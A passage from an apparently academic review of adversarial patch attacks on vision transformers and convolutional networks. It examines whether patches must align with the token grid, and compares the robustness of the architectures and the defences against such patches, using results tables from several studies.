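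Against a patch made with the ordinary loss, the same repair raised the score only from 31.8 to 33.4. Capturing attention through one token is thus enough to disable this model, but ordinary patches can disrupt it by other means. Unlike a plain vision transformer, DETR applies overlapping convolutions before attention, so one token can collect information from a whole patch whether or not the patch aligns with the token grid.

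### When four tokens share the patch

We can roughly estimate whether partial control of four tokens should capture less attention than full control of one by considering the class token's first attention step and leaving out normalisation and position embeddings. The score of a cell is then a weighted sum of its input values, and the same weights apply to the four quarters of a straddling patch, taken together, as to an aligned patch. If the patch replaces the same clean pixel values in both cases, the largest score increases that the quarters can produce therefore add up to s, the largest increase that an aligned patch can produce.

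Suppose the four quarters share this increase equally. With s = 5.28, the aligned patch takes half the attention, while each straddled token gets an increase of only 1.32 and the four together take 7 percent. For the four to take half, each needs an increase of 3.88, which requires s = 15.5. At that value, an aligned patch would take more than 99.99 percent.

Misalignment should thus weaken an attack substantially if the aligned patch's score is barely high enough to capture attention, whereas a patch with a much higher score can lose much of it and still dominate. The estimate also covers only the first attention step. Afterwards the four tokens can exchange information, and an attacker who optimises through the whole network can use later layers to combine their effects.

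Gu and colleagues likewise say that randomly placed patches have a lower fooling rate because a misaligned patch is less likely to mislead attention. They support this with the fooling rate, not with attention weights measured on misaligned patches.

Lovisotto and colleagues' tests with smaller patches show how quickly an attack weakens when the attacker controls only part of a cell. All the patches were inside one cell, in the top left corner of the image. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

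| Side of patch (pixels) | Share of cell | ViT-tiny | ViT-base | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 56% | 0.0 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 39.2 |
| 8 | 25% | 34.7 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 65.3 |
| No patch | 0% | 73.6 | 85.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 |

A 12-pixel patch covers about as much of a cell as a randomly placed 16-pixel patch covers, on average, of the cell it overlaps most. It was still very damaging to three of the four models. An 8-pixel patch was much weaker. It covers as much of its cell as one quarter of a 16-pixel patch split evenly across four cells. An attacker could fill the other three quarters of the split patch with the original pixels, so a well-optimised split patch should do at least as much damage as its best quarter alone. These tests don't measure how much the other three quarters add.

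### Concentrated and scattered pixels

Fu and colleagues tested control over several cells with a variant called Sparse Patch-Fool. The attacker may change a fixed number of pixels and chooses which ones, within a given number of cells. At 0.5 percent of the image the budget is 251 pixels, nearly one full cell. The results, in percent robust accuracy, were:

| Cells the attacker may use | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
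|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| All 196 | 3.57 | 0.16 |

DeiT-small is the weaker model when the changed pixels are all in one cell, but the ranking reverses when they are spread over the whole image. Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers are especially vulnerable to a high density of changed pixels within a cell. This fits the idea that an attacker must strongly control a token to capture attention.

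The row for four cells complicates this. The attacker there controls about a quarter of each cell on average, as with a straddling patch, yet the attack on DeiT-small became stronger, so partial control of four tokens can evidently be enough. However, this attacker picks four cells that receive much attention, anywhere in the image, and then the most useful pixels in each. A straddling patch is limited to one solid corner block in each of four neighbouring cells. The experiment varies density, not alignment, so it offers only indirect evidence about misaligned patches.

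When an attack changes only part of one cell, DeiT-small is more accurate than ResNet-50 at the smaller of two pixel budgets and less accurate at the larger. With 0.1 percent of the image's pixels changed (about 50), DeiT-small kept 59.74 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 48.96 percent. With 0.3 percent changed (about 150), DeiT-small kept 26.84 percent and ResNet-50 kept 30.69 percent. One quarter of a straddling patch has 64 pixels, which is between these two budgets.

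The size of each change had a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel of one cell by at most 8/255 of its range, DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50, with 66.83 percent accuracy against 51.16 percent. Without the limit, accuracy fell to 6.25 percent for DeiT-small and 24.00 percent for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues found no such reversal, since even their barely visible patches fooled DeiT-small more often than ResNet-50, on 4.1 percent of images against 2.9 percent. They had trained both networks with the same recipe, whereas Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained models, so training may explain part of the reversal.

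### Smoothing or removing attention

If captured attention causes the errors, making it harder to capture should reduce them. Gu and colleagues tested this by dividing every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ / T)

Here Zᵢⱼ is the original score between token i's query and token j's key. In the example with 197 tokens, a score of 5.28 gives a token half the attention at T = 1 but only 6.7 percent at T = 2, where the attacker needs a score of 10.56 to reach half. Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made the transformer more robust to patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images.

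This supports their explanation but does not settle it. Their claim that smoothing always brings the attacked output closer to the clean one can't hold in general, because smoothing moves the output away from the clean one even without an attack. A higher temperature also changes the gradients the attacker follows, so some of the measured gain could come from a weaker attack. The defence only raises the score the attacker needs, so it should help least against a patch with a large margin to spare.

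Related evidence comes from *PatchGuard* (2025), which studies anomaly detection rather than patch attacks. It argues that a layer is harder to attack when each token attends to many others. In a test on brain scans, sorted into five groups by how widely the model spread its attention, the groups with wider attention were less vulnerable. The same trend appeared in an adversarially trained model, which also spread its attention more widely overall. Since the groups contained different images, something other than attention could have caused the trend.

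MLP-Mixer cuts an image into the same kind of grid as a vision transformer but has no attention. It mixes information between cells with learned weights that stay fixed from image to image, so an attacker can change the content of a token but can't raise the weight given to it. Gu and colleagues fooled Mixer-base on 31.36 percent of images with a one-cell patch, about the same rate as for ResNet-50 and about half the rate for DeiT-small.

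An aligned patch gives the attacker a whole token in both DeiT-small and Mixer-base, but only DeiT-small, the transformer, was unusually vulnerable. This is evidence that the grid alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Mixer-base is larger and differs in more than attention. Testing Mixer with misaligned patches would help show whether alignment still matters when the attacker can't change the weights used to mix tokens.

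### Where in the network the patch acts

In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed that adversarial patches are active in only a few layers and then have little further effect on how attention changes. Sun and colleagues describe these as typically the middle layers. Liu and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that masks tokens with unusually high attention in those layers. It detected more than 95 percent of adversarial patches.

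Lovisotto and colleagues' results suggest that the attacker has some choice of layer. When they aimed the attention loss at a single layer of DeiT-base, targeting the eighth layer worked best and reduced accuracy to 18.4 percent, while targeting the second reduced it to 56.1 percent. On ViT-base, targeting the first layer worked best and reduced accuracy to zero. Some attacks succeeded although attention in the last layer had barely changed, so an attention map of that layer alone can miss a successful patch. High attention is also an unreliable sign of the adversarial region. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) added a second patch that drew attention away from the one causing the error.

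## Moving a finished patch versus optimising a new one off the grid

The claim that a patch on a vision transformer must be aligned with the token grid can refer to three different attacks. An attacker can optimise a patch for one position and then move it without changing its pixels, optimise a new patch for a position off the grid, or optimise a single patch to work at any position. Researchers sometimes treat evidence about one of these attacks as evidence about another.

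A patch that works at every position shows, for all three, that the attack survives any shift and that misaligned positions are vulnerable. A patch that fails after a shift gives much weaker evidence that the new position is resistant, because different pixels might succeed there.

### Shifting a finished patch

Gu and colleagues optimised 16-pixel patches for single token cells and then moved them without further optimisation. The table gives fooling rates in percent. Where an entry has two numbers, they are for moves along the two axes.

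| Move | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 30.6 |
| 1 pixel, one axis | 2.54 / 2.30 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| 1 pixel, both axes | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 16 pixels, one axis | 29.15 / 28.37 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 8.43 / 8.13 | 0.31 / 0.18 |
| 16 pixels, both axes | 21.23 | 0.49 | 4.97 | 0.35 |
| 32 pixels, one axis | 18.19 / 17.32 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 4.26 / 3.88 | 0.48 / 0.40 |

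Moving the patch by one pixel makes it almost harmless on all four networks. Moving it by 16 pixels, onto the next cell, leaves 28 to 29 percent on DeiT-tiny and about 8 percent on DeiT-small. The ResNets stay below 1 percent after every move, so the patch regains some of its effect at whole cells only on the transformers.

Gu and colleagues call a patch "highly effective" after it is moved to align exactly with another cell, a description that fits DeiT-tiny better than DeiT-small. If the rates are calculated over all images, a one-cell move preserves 46 percent of the original effect on DeiT-tiny and 14 percent on DeiT-small. If they are calculated only over images that the patch had fooled before the move, the figures are 29 and 8 percent. Either way, most patches for DeiT-small stop working even when they align exactly with the neighbouring cell.

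The fooling rate also drops more the farther the patch moves. On DeiT-small, moving the patch two cells gives about half the fooling rate of moving it one cell, although neither move changes the patch's embedded content. One possible cause is the position embedding, which may differ more between distant cells than between neighbours. Another is that the moved patch uncovers one part of the picture and hides a different one. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

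A test with much larger patches helps to explain why misaligned moves fail. The patches were 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. When aligned, they cover exactly 49 cells. The misaligned moves shifted the patch by four pixels instead of one. Fooling rates are again in percent.

| Move | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, one axis | 12.75 / 12.5 | 11.25 / 9.75 | 5.25 / 5.75 | 6.25 / 6.5 |
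| 4 pixels, both axes | 13.5 | 8.5 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 16 pixels, one axis | 54 / 54 | 11.5 / 10.25 | 34.5 / 35 | 5.75 / 7.25 |
| 16 pixels, both axes | 33 | 9 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| 64 pixels, one axis | 30.75 / 31 | 9.5 / 9.25 | 22 / 18.25 | 6 / 5.5 |
| 64 pixels, both axes | 17.5 | 8.25 | 9.75 | 6 |

All these rates are multiples of 0.25 percent, which suggests a sample of about 400 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Patches of this size almost always succeed before they are moved. Even a barely visible version fooled each of the four networks on at least 98 percent of images.

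Moving the patch four pixels along one axis cut its fooling rate on DeiT-small to about 5 percent, no higher than on ResNet-50, while a 16-pixel move left 35 percent. The mismatch between the patch's pixels and the embedding weights explains this failure better than the loss of full coverage does. After the four-pixel move, the attacker's pixels still fill 42 of the 49 cells, so the patch should have kept most of its effect if coverage were the cause. Some of the remaining 5 percent may come from hiding a quarter of the picture.

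Convolutional networks show this fragility too. Karmon and colleagues saw the one-pixel failure on Inception v3, a convolutional network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Their 42-pixel patches also failed on other images unless a border of the source image moved with them. Optimising a patch for one image and one position evidently fits it to the surrounding pixels too, whether or not the network has a token grid.

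Gu and colleagues likewise found that their patches rarely worked on other images. A 16-pixel patch made for one image fooled DeiT-small on 2.1 percent of other images and DeiT-tiny on 6.4 percent. Both rates are higher than when the patch was shifted by one pixel on its original image, and lower than when it was shifted by one cell. For any pair of the four networks, a 16-pixel patch made for one fooled the other in at most 2.2 percent of cases.

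### Optimising a patch for a misaligned position

When Gu and colleagues placed patches at random instead of aligning them with the token grid, their fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5 to 47.9 percent. They must have optimised a new patch for each position, because shifted patches would have failed almost every time. Re-optimising therefore recovers most of the fooling rate lost by shifting a patch. The remaining loss is 13.6 percentage points, or a little over a fifth of the aligned rate.

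That loss could come from breaking the alignment or from moving the patch to a less favourable part of the image. For DeiT, the second explanation is unlikely. Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate at each aligned position and found similar values across the whole image, even for photographs with the object in the centre. Lovisotto and colleagues moved their aligned patch from the top left corner to the centre and optimised it again. Robust accuracy changed only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent on ViT-base and from 13.1 to 11.7 percent on DeiT-base.

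Position can matter more when a patch is large enough to hide the object. In tests on German traffic signs, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compared random positions with positions chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions that most influence a network's output. Random placement was generally less effective for patches of 32 and 64 pixels. A patch on the most influential region may cover the sign itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grid alignment.

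Croce and Hein tested misalignment more directly. They used 16-pixel patches in 196 aligned positions, one for each token cell, and in 169 straddling positions, each centred on a grid intersection. They optimised patches separately for both types of position, and the attack maximised the margin loss:

margin loss = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

One experiment mapped the loss after 100 rounds of the attack at every patch position. The attack succeeds when the loss is above zero. On DeiT-small, patches aligned with the token grid reached much higher losses than patches straddling token boundaries. ResNet-50 and XCiT-small showed no particular difference between the two.

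To measure robust accuracy, they ran their two-stage search separately for aligned and straddling patches. The long second stage covered the best fifth of the positions for each type, about 39 aligned and 34 straddling per image.

DeiT-small's accuracy was 0.0 percent with either type of patch. XCiT-small's was 6.7 percent against aligned patches, 4.9 percent against straddling ones, and 4.1 percent when the attacker could use whichever worked. ResNet-50's was less than 2 percent against each type and 1.2 percent when the attacker could use either.

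### Why a higher loss need not mean more errors

On DeiT-small, aligned patches produce a much higher loss than straddling patches but no more errors. This can happen because the margin loss measures how far the leading wrong class is ahead of the correct one, and any lead counts as an error. If every image had a margin of 12 with aligned patches and 3 with straddling patches, accuracy would be zero in both cases.

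The search over positions adds to the divergence. The maps show the loss at every position, but an image counts as misclassified if the patch succeeds in just one. Straddling patches could therefore fail in most positions and still reduce accuracy to zero.

A result of 0.0 percent for both placements therefore shows that an attacker who can choose among many straddling positions doesn't need an aligned one, but not that the two placements are equally easy to attack. Gu and colleagues tested something different, because they placed the patch at random and the attacker couldn't choose its position.

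The two attacks also differ in strength. With aligned patches, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on only 61.5 percent of images, while Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of the larger DeiT-base to zero with a patch fixed in one corner. The models' training differed, but the gap suggests that Gu and colleagues' attack missed many patches that would have worked. A stronger attack might shrink the 13.6-point loss from random placement. Croce and Hein do not report the most useful figure, which is the share of individual straddling positions at which the margin ends above zero.

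### The advantage of straddling patches on XCiT

Straddling patches were stronger on XCiT-small. Based on the published percentages, 67 of 1,000 images survived the aligned attack, 49 survived the straddling attack and 41 survived both. This means 26 images fell only to straddling patches and 8 fell only to aligned ones. If the two placements were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3 percent of the time. The straddling attack also had fewer positions to try, which makes its advantage more convincing.

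The result still comes from one trained network. XCiT also makes its tokens with overlapping convolutions, so even an aligned patch can affect neighbouring tokens. XCiT's weakness to straddling patches is therefore poor evidence about a plain vision transformer, where an aligned patch enters exactly one token.

In their introduction, Croce and Hein say that on networks with separate input tokens, a patch should preferably cover several tokens instead of one. Their accuracy figures support this only for XCiT-small. On DeiT-small, accuracy is zero with both placements, and the aligned patch does better on the loss.

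The paper also gives two different sizes for the overlap between a straddling patch and each cell. In the main text, each patch covers a quarter of four neighbouring cells, or 8 by 8 pixels per cell. A figure caption gives the overlap as 4 by 4, which is probably a slip. Four corners of that size would form a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, but the same caption gives the patch size as 16 by 16.

### Partial control of a token

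Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) concluded in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* that transformers can compensate for changes within a token, which seems to conflict with the success of straddling patches. They let an attacker change five square blocks in an image. When the blocks were as large as a token cell, ResNets withstood the attack better than transformers. With smaller blocks, the transformers did as well as the ResNets or better.

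However, smaller blocks also give the attacker fewer pixels. Another of their tests fixed the number of pixels at 256 and compared one full block with single pixels scattered anywhere in the image. DeiT kept 17.27 percent accuracy against the block but only 4.65 percent against the scattered pixels. For ViT at the usual resolution, the figures were 13.62 and 5.98 percent. The scattered attack was stronger even though it probably controlled only a small part of any one token.

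ResNet-50 was also less accurate against scattered pixels (13.95 percent) than against the block (19.90 percent), so the freedom to choose the most useful pixels explains part of the gain. A straddling patch doesn't offer that freedom. Still, the scattered attack shows that partial control of many tokens can be at least as damaging as full control of one, which makes the success of straddling patches on DeiT-small less surprising.

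### One patch for every position

Brown and colleagues included random positions in the average that their universal patches maximise. On a vision transformer with 16-pixel cells, those positions include all 256 possible offsets from the grid. Write J(p, o) for the average log-probability of the target class that patch p achieves at offset o. Then

max over p of [average over o of J(p, o)] ≤ average over o of [max over p of J(p, o)]

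A single patch used at every offset can never do better on average than a set of patches each optimised for its own offset, because each patch in the set only has to work at one offset.

An attacker who doesn't know how a 64-pixel patch will line up with the token grid has to account for 49 × 49 = 2,401 different 16-pixel squares, any of which could fill a token cell that lies wholly inside the patch. If the attacker knows that the patch will be aligned, only 16 of those squares matter.

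For convolutional networks, random placement during optimisation largely removes the fragility of shifted patches. Karmon and colleagues drew a random image and position in every round, then tested the finished patches at every second pixel of images not used in the optimisation. The same network had recovered when a specialised patch was shifted by one pixel. With the new patches, it gave the target class a probability of at least 0.9 at 83 percent of positions on average, and it stopped predicting the original class at 97 percent. These patches could take pixel values outside the valid range, an advantage that a printed patch doesn't have.

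*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* applied the idea to transformers under the name G-Patch. The method trains a small convolutional network, the generator, to turn random noise into a patch, rather than adjusting the patch's pixels directly. Each patch is placed at a random position on an image, and the attacked transformer computes the probability of the target class. Training updates only the generator. After 40 passes through the data, the method keeps the best patch.

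The table gives the percentage of initially correctly classified images that a randomly placed patch caused to be classified as the target class. The third column gives the smallest number of 16-pixel cells that a patch of that size fully covers.

| Side of patch (pixels) | Share of image | Fewest full cells | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
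| 64 | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are the base and large versions of ViT with 16-pixel cells. A single 80-pixel patch fools the base model on nearly every image regardless of how it aligns with the grid, but a 48-pixel patch almost always fails.

One hypothesis for this steep rise is that the patch must control a certain number of whole tokens at every offset. Between 48 and 80 pixels, the patch's area grows 2.8 times, while the minimum number of cells it fully covers at any offset grows fourfold. Swin-B fits the hypothesis in one respect. It starts from 4-pixel cells, so a 48-pixel patch always fills at least 121 of them and already succeeds on 59.5 percent of images.

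Area alone could also explain much of the rise, since larger patches give the attacker more pixels and hide more of the picture. The attack's success rate on Swin-B also grows with patch size, although the patch always fills some of Swin-B's cells completely. Swin also differs from ViT in more than its grid. Attacking a ViT with 32-pixel cells would help test the hypothesis. An 80-pixel patch can land where it fills only one of those cells, so it should do much worse than on ViT-B/16 if full cells matter. Sorting the existing results by offset would also help, because a 64-pixel patch on ViT-B/16 fills 16 cells when aligned and nine when it is off the grid on both axes, but *Random Position Adversarial Patch* gives only averages over positions.

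The paper credits its generator with removing the need for alignment, but it doesn't compare the generator with direct optimisation under the same random placement. A convolutional generator may tend to produce patterns in which neighbouring pixels are similar, and the embeddings of these patterns change less when they shift by a pixel. Training at random positions would favour the same patterns without a generator, so the published results can't show whether the generator or the random placement mattered.

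*Random Position Adversarial Patch* also describes a test of printed patches against ViT-B/16. The patches were printed on A4 paper with a laser printer, placed beside objects indoors and outdoors, and photographed with a phone, under conditions that included tilted cameras and bent paper. The paper shows example photographs in which the attack worked but gives no success rate or number of attempts. A tilted or bent patch has no edges parallel to the token grid and so can't be aligned with it, which means that even one success shows that a patch can work without alignment.

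### Patches from methods made for convolutional networks

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence from random placement. They fine-tuned four ViT-base models with 16-pixel cells to decide whether an image shows a person. They then adapted a method other researchers designed to hide people from convolutional detectors. During optimisation, they rotated, scaled and distorted each patch, added clothing-like creases, and placed it at random.

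The patches made the models miss people in 40.04 to 99.97 percent of cases. The most resistant model was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the most vulnerable was DINO, which was trained on images without labels. Cools and colleagues say the results confirm that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. However, their results table lists a separate number of optimisation steps for each transformer, from 3,024 to 5,328, so they apparently reused the method and optimised a new patch for each model. The paper shows a patch made for one transformer applied to another, but only on a single image.

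The patches were also very large, starting at 128 by 128 pixels, about a third of the image, and resized in the tests to between 30 and 60 percent of the image size. A 128-pixel patch fills at least 49 cells at any offset. It can also hide much of a person, especially since the images were cropped around the objects. Cools and colleagues did not test random noise or another harmless pattern of the same size, leaving that comparison to future work, so part of the reported success may come simply from the patch covering the person. The experiment still shows that direct optimisation with random placement can produce working patches for transformers without a generator, at least at this size.

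### Missing measurements by offset

A complete map of a finished patch's success across positions would show how closely it follows the grid. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, built such a map for ResNet-50 by pasting ten published universal patches at every second pixel of ImageNet photographs, without optimising them again.

One of these patches, 50 pixels wide, fooled ResNet-50 on 39 percent of images at random positions. On 84 percent of images, it worked in at least one position. An attacker who chooses the position well can therefore succeed far more often than the average over positions, even against a network without a token grid.

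The first release of the map doesn't include a transformer, although Kimhi and colleagues plan to add ViT and ConvNeXt. With steps of two pixels, the same procedure would sample 64 of the 256 grid offsets on a ViT with 16-pixel cells. If a universal patch's success depends on covering whole cells, it should rise and fall every 16 pixels. Any effect of the object's position would follow the picture instead of the grid.

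### Which claims about alignment hold

*Random Position Adversarial Patch* states that earlier patches for vision transformers "must be precisely aligned with the input image patches", citing the one-pixel shift in Gu and colleagues' experiment. This is true of a small patch optimised for one image and one cell and then moved. Even then, alignment is necessary but not enough, since moving the patch by exactly one cell keeps it aligned but leaves a fooling rate of just 8 percent on DeiT-small. The statement is wrong about where transformers can be attacked, because patches optimised off the grid also succeed.

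Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack for any location "as long as the adversarial patch aligns" with the model's cells. The condition follows from their loss, which raises the attention on one chosen key. A misaligned patch contributes to several keys, so the attacker would have to choose one or combine the loss over all of them. Other losses don't have this limit. For example, Croce and Hein's margin loss depends only on the network's output, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a token.

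The claim that misalignment makes an attack harder has better support. Random placement lowers the fooling rate on DeiT-small, and patches that straddle token boundaries reach a lower loss on the same architecture. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the attack's strength, and the effect disappears from the accuracy figures once the attacker can search over positions.

An 80-pixel universal patch clearly does not need to be aligned with the token grid to work on ViT-B/16. The failure of the 48-pixel G-Patch is harder to interpret because no aligned version was available for comparison. It may have failed because it was not aligned with the grid, or because a single patch covering 4.6 percent of the image is too small to force a chosen class on every photograph.

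## Convolutional and hybrid networks under the same patches

A ResNet does not cut its input into 16-pixel cells, so a patch has no token grid to align with. If full control of one token makes vision transformers vulnerable, a ResNet should resist one-cell patches better, and placing the patches at random should narrow the gap. Most published comparisons don't isolate this effect, because the networks differ in training as well as architecture, and the attacks differ in strength and patch placement. This section mainly compares networks trained without adversarial examples.

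### Pairs of networks with the same training

Gu and colleagues first checked how much robustness depends on details other than the choice between convolution and attention. On CIFAR-10, a single-patch attack fooled a standard ResNet-18 on 35.9 percent of images. Adding weight standardisation, which rescales the filters, and group normalisation, which rescales activations in groups of channels, raised the fooling rate to 71.1 percent, while clean accuracy stayed between 93 and 94 percent. Because two techniques unrelated to attention nearly doubled the rate, a difference in robustness between two downloaded models is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

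They therefore trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters and 78.8 percent clean accuracy, close to DeiT-small's 22 million and 79.9 percent. The smaller pair is less well matched, since ResNet-18 has 12 million parameters and 69.4 percent accuracy, while DeiT-tiny has 5 million and 72.2 percent. The table gives fooling rates in percent for patches that each cover exactly one token cell.

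| Cells attacked | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 95.4 | 59.3 | 95.8 | 73.8 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 |

An attacker needs two cells on ResNet-50 to do about as much damage as one cell does on DeiT-small. Successful attacks also took more rounds on the ResNets, averaging 455 on ResNet-50 compared with 294 on DeiT-small, and 342 on ResNet-18 compared with 65 on DeiT-tiny. This is the best evidence that a plain transformer is more vulnerable to an aligned patch than a ResNet of similar size, at least under this attack.

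### Where in the picture the patch works

The rates for one cell are averages over the whole image. The supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, the conference version of the same study, lists the fooling rate at each of the 196 aligned positions. It also gives maps for two sets of photographs, one with the objects in the corners and one with the objects in the centre. The averages below, in percent, come from those maps.

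| Part of the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18, objects in corners | DeiT-tiny, objects in centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cells nearest the corners | 18 | 58 | 40 | 70 |
| 16 cells in the centre | 42 | 73 | 56 | 77 |
| Lowest and highest single cell | 9 and 48 | 42 and 78 | 33 and 63 | 61 and 83 |

On ResNet-50, a patch in the centre succeeds more than twice as often as one near a corner. On DeiT-small, the success rate still varies with position, but much less. The rate at each position apparently comes from about 100 images, giving a standard error of around 5 points, so some of the variation on DeiT-small is noise.

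Gu and colleagues used the two special sets to test whether central patches work better only because ImageNet photographs tend to have their main object in the middle. ResNet-18 was still most vulnerable in the centre when the objects were in the corners, so they concluded that the pattern comes from the architecture. They suggest that a central pixel influences more units of a convolutional network than an edge pixel does.

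Image content probably still has some effect on how often patches succeed. In the ResNet-18 map, patches succeed 50 percent of the time along one edge of the image and 38 percent along the opposite edge, a difference that distance from the centre can't explain.

Moving a patch to a new offset from the transformer's grid should hardly matter to a ResNet, but moving it to a new part of the image can matter a great deal. If a ResNet were trained against patches near the edges and then tested with patches in the centre, its accuracy might drop simply because the centre was already more vulnerable, even if the training had carried over perfectly. A fair test needs a copy of the network that was not trained against patches, attacked at the same positions.

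Comparing aligned with straddling patches largely avoids this problem. Straddling patches lie slightly closer to the centre on average, because none of them touches the border. Averaging the four cells around each grid intersection in the ResNet-50 map gives a predicted fooling rate of 31.2 percent for straddling patches, against 30.6 percent for aligned ones. The two sets of positions are therefore well balanced, so any larger difference on a transformer should come from the grid.

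The map also helps interpret the test with random placement, which lowered DeiT-small's fooling rate to 47.9 percent. Gu and colleagues say the transformer was still more vulnerable than the ResNet but don't give the ResNet's rate. If that rate stayed near 31 percent, as the map suggests, the gap between the two networks shrank from 31 points to about 17, and nearly half of the transformer's disadvantage in this experiment depended on alignment.

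### How the choice of cell changes the gap

Fu and colleagues compared the official pretrained DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 images. They attacked one cell per image, chosen either at random or by its influence on the network. For DeiT they measured influence by attention, and for ResNet by the size of the gradient. The results, in percent robust accuracy, were:

| Choice of cell | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-base | ResNet-152 |
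|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.21 | 20.43 | 7.41 | 31.57 | 24.76 | 32.09 |
| By influence | 4.01 | 12.66 | 6.25 | 24.00 | 22.12 | 22.64 |

Choosing the cell well lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 8 to 9 points and the DeiT models' by only 1 to 3, which fits the position maps. Attacks at random or arbitrary positions therefore make ResNets look relatively strong. Fu and colleagues write that DeiT models are consistently less robust than ResNets of similar size, but for the largest pair the gap nearly disappears once the attacker chooses the cell. DeiT-base falls clearly behind ResNet-152 only when the attack also uses their attention loss, which has no ResNet counterpart and lowers DeiT-base's accuracy to 18.95 percent.

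Lovisotto and colleagues fixed the patch in the top left corner, then repeated the test with it in the centre. Gu and colleagues' map shows a particularly large difference between the families at the corner, with a fooling rate of 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 67 percent for DeiT-small. The next table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of two networks attacked with the same classification loss and no attention term.

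| Position and optimiser | ResNet-50 | DeiT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Corner, without momentum | 55.1 | 36.0 |
| Corner, with momentum | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Centre, without momentum | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Centre, with momentum | 31.1 | 20.9 |

With the patch in the centre, DeiT-base looks slightly more robust than ResNet-50 under the weaker attack but less robust under the stronger one. With momentum, ResNet-50 leads by 32 points when the patch is in the corner but by only 10 when it is in the centre. Any one of these four tests alone could therefore suggest a large advantage for the convolutional network, a moderate one or none.

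### What stronger attacks do to the ranking

The earlier differences between networks almost disappeared under the attack by Croce and Hein, which searches over positions and optimises longest at the most promising ones. When the attacker could use aligned or straddling patches, ResNet-50 kept 1.2 percent accuracy and DeiT-small kept none. Fu and colleagues had reported a gap of nearly 18 points between the two, with ResNet-50 at 24.00 percent, on a different set of images.

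Weak attacks on ResNets did not necessarily create the other 17 points. Croce and Hein changed the optimiser and the search over positions together, and the search alone can hide a real difference between networks. An attacker with dozens of positions to try could bring both networks' accuracy near zero, even if a patch fooled one network at twice as many positions as the other.

Only Croce and Hein's test on DeiT-base, with the patch fixed in the corner, isolates the effect of the optimisation. The drop from 13.1 percent to zero shows that an earlier attack had overstated a transformer's robustness. They report no such test for ResNet-50, so it isn't clear which family's robustness weak attacks had overstated more. Lovisotto and colleagues' results suggest it was the transformers', since DeiT-base lost 19 to 23 points when momentum was added and ResNet-50 only 6 to 10. Running Croce and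 Hein's attack at fixed positions on Gu and colleagues' matched pairs would largely settle the question.

A very weak attack can completely change the robustness ranking. Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, attacked the aligned cell with the largest gradient in about twenty pretrained models. They conclude that transformers with separate cells are far less robust than convolutional networks, but their results are mixed. The plain ViT kept 59.5 percent accuracy, more than ResNet-50 (38.3 percent) and ResNet-101 (54.5 percent), while a small third-generation DeiT model kept only 21.3 percent.

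The plain ViT's score mostly reflects the limits of the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced a ViT-base model with the same clean accuracy from 85 percent to 0.1 percent, even though they could not move their patch. When an attack misses that many working patches, its scores partly measure how hard each network is to optimise against.

### What the training recipe contributes

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, showed how much training alone can change a ResNet's robustness. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-small for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) each, and both reached about 77 percent clean accuracy. DeiT's recipe included three forms of data augmentation, which varies the training images, while ResNet-50's standard recipe had none of the three. They then attacked both models with up to four patches covering at most 10 percent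 of the image in total. This time the transformer did much better, with 47.7 percent robust accuracy against 19.7 percent for the ResNet.

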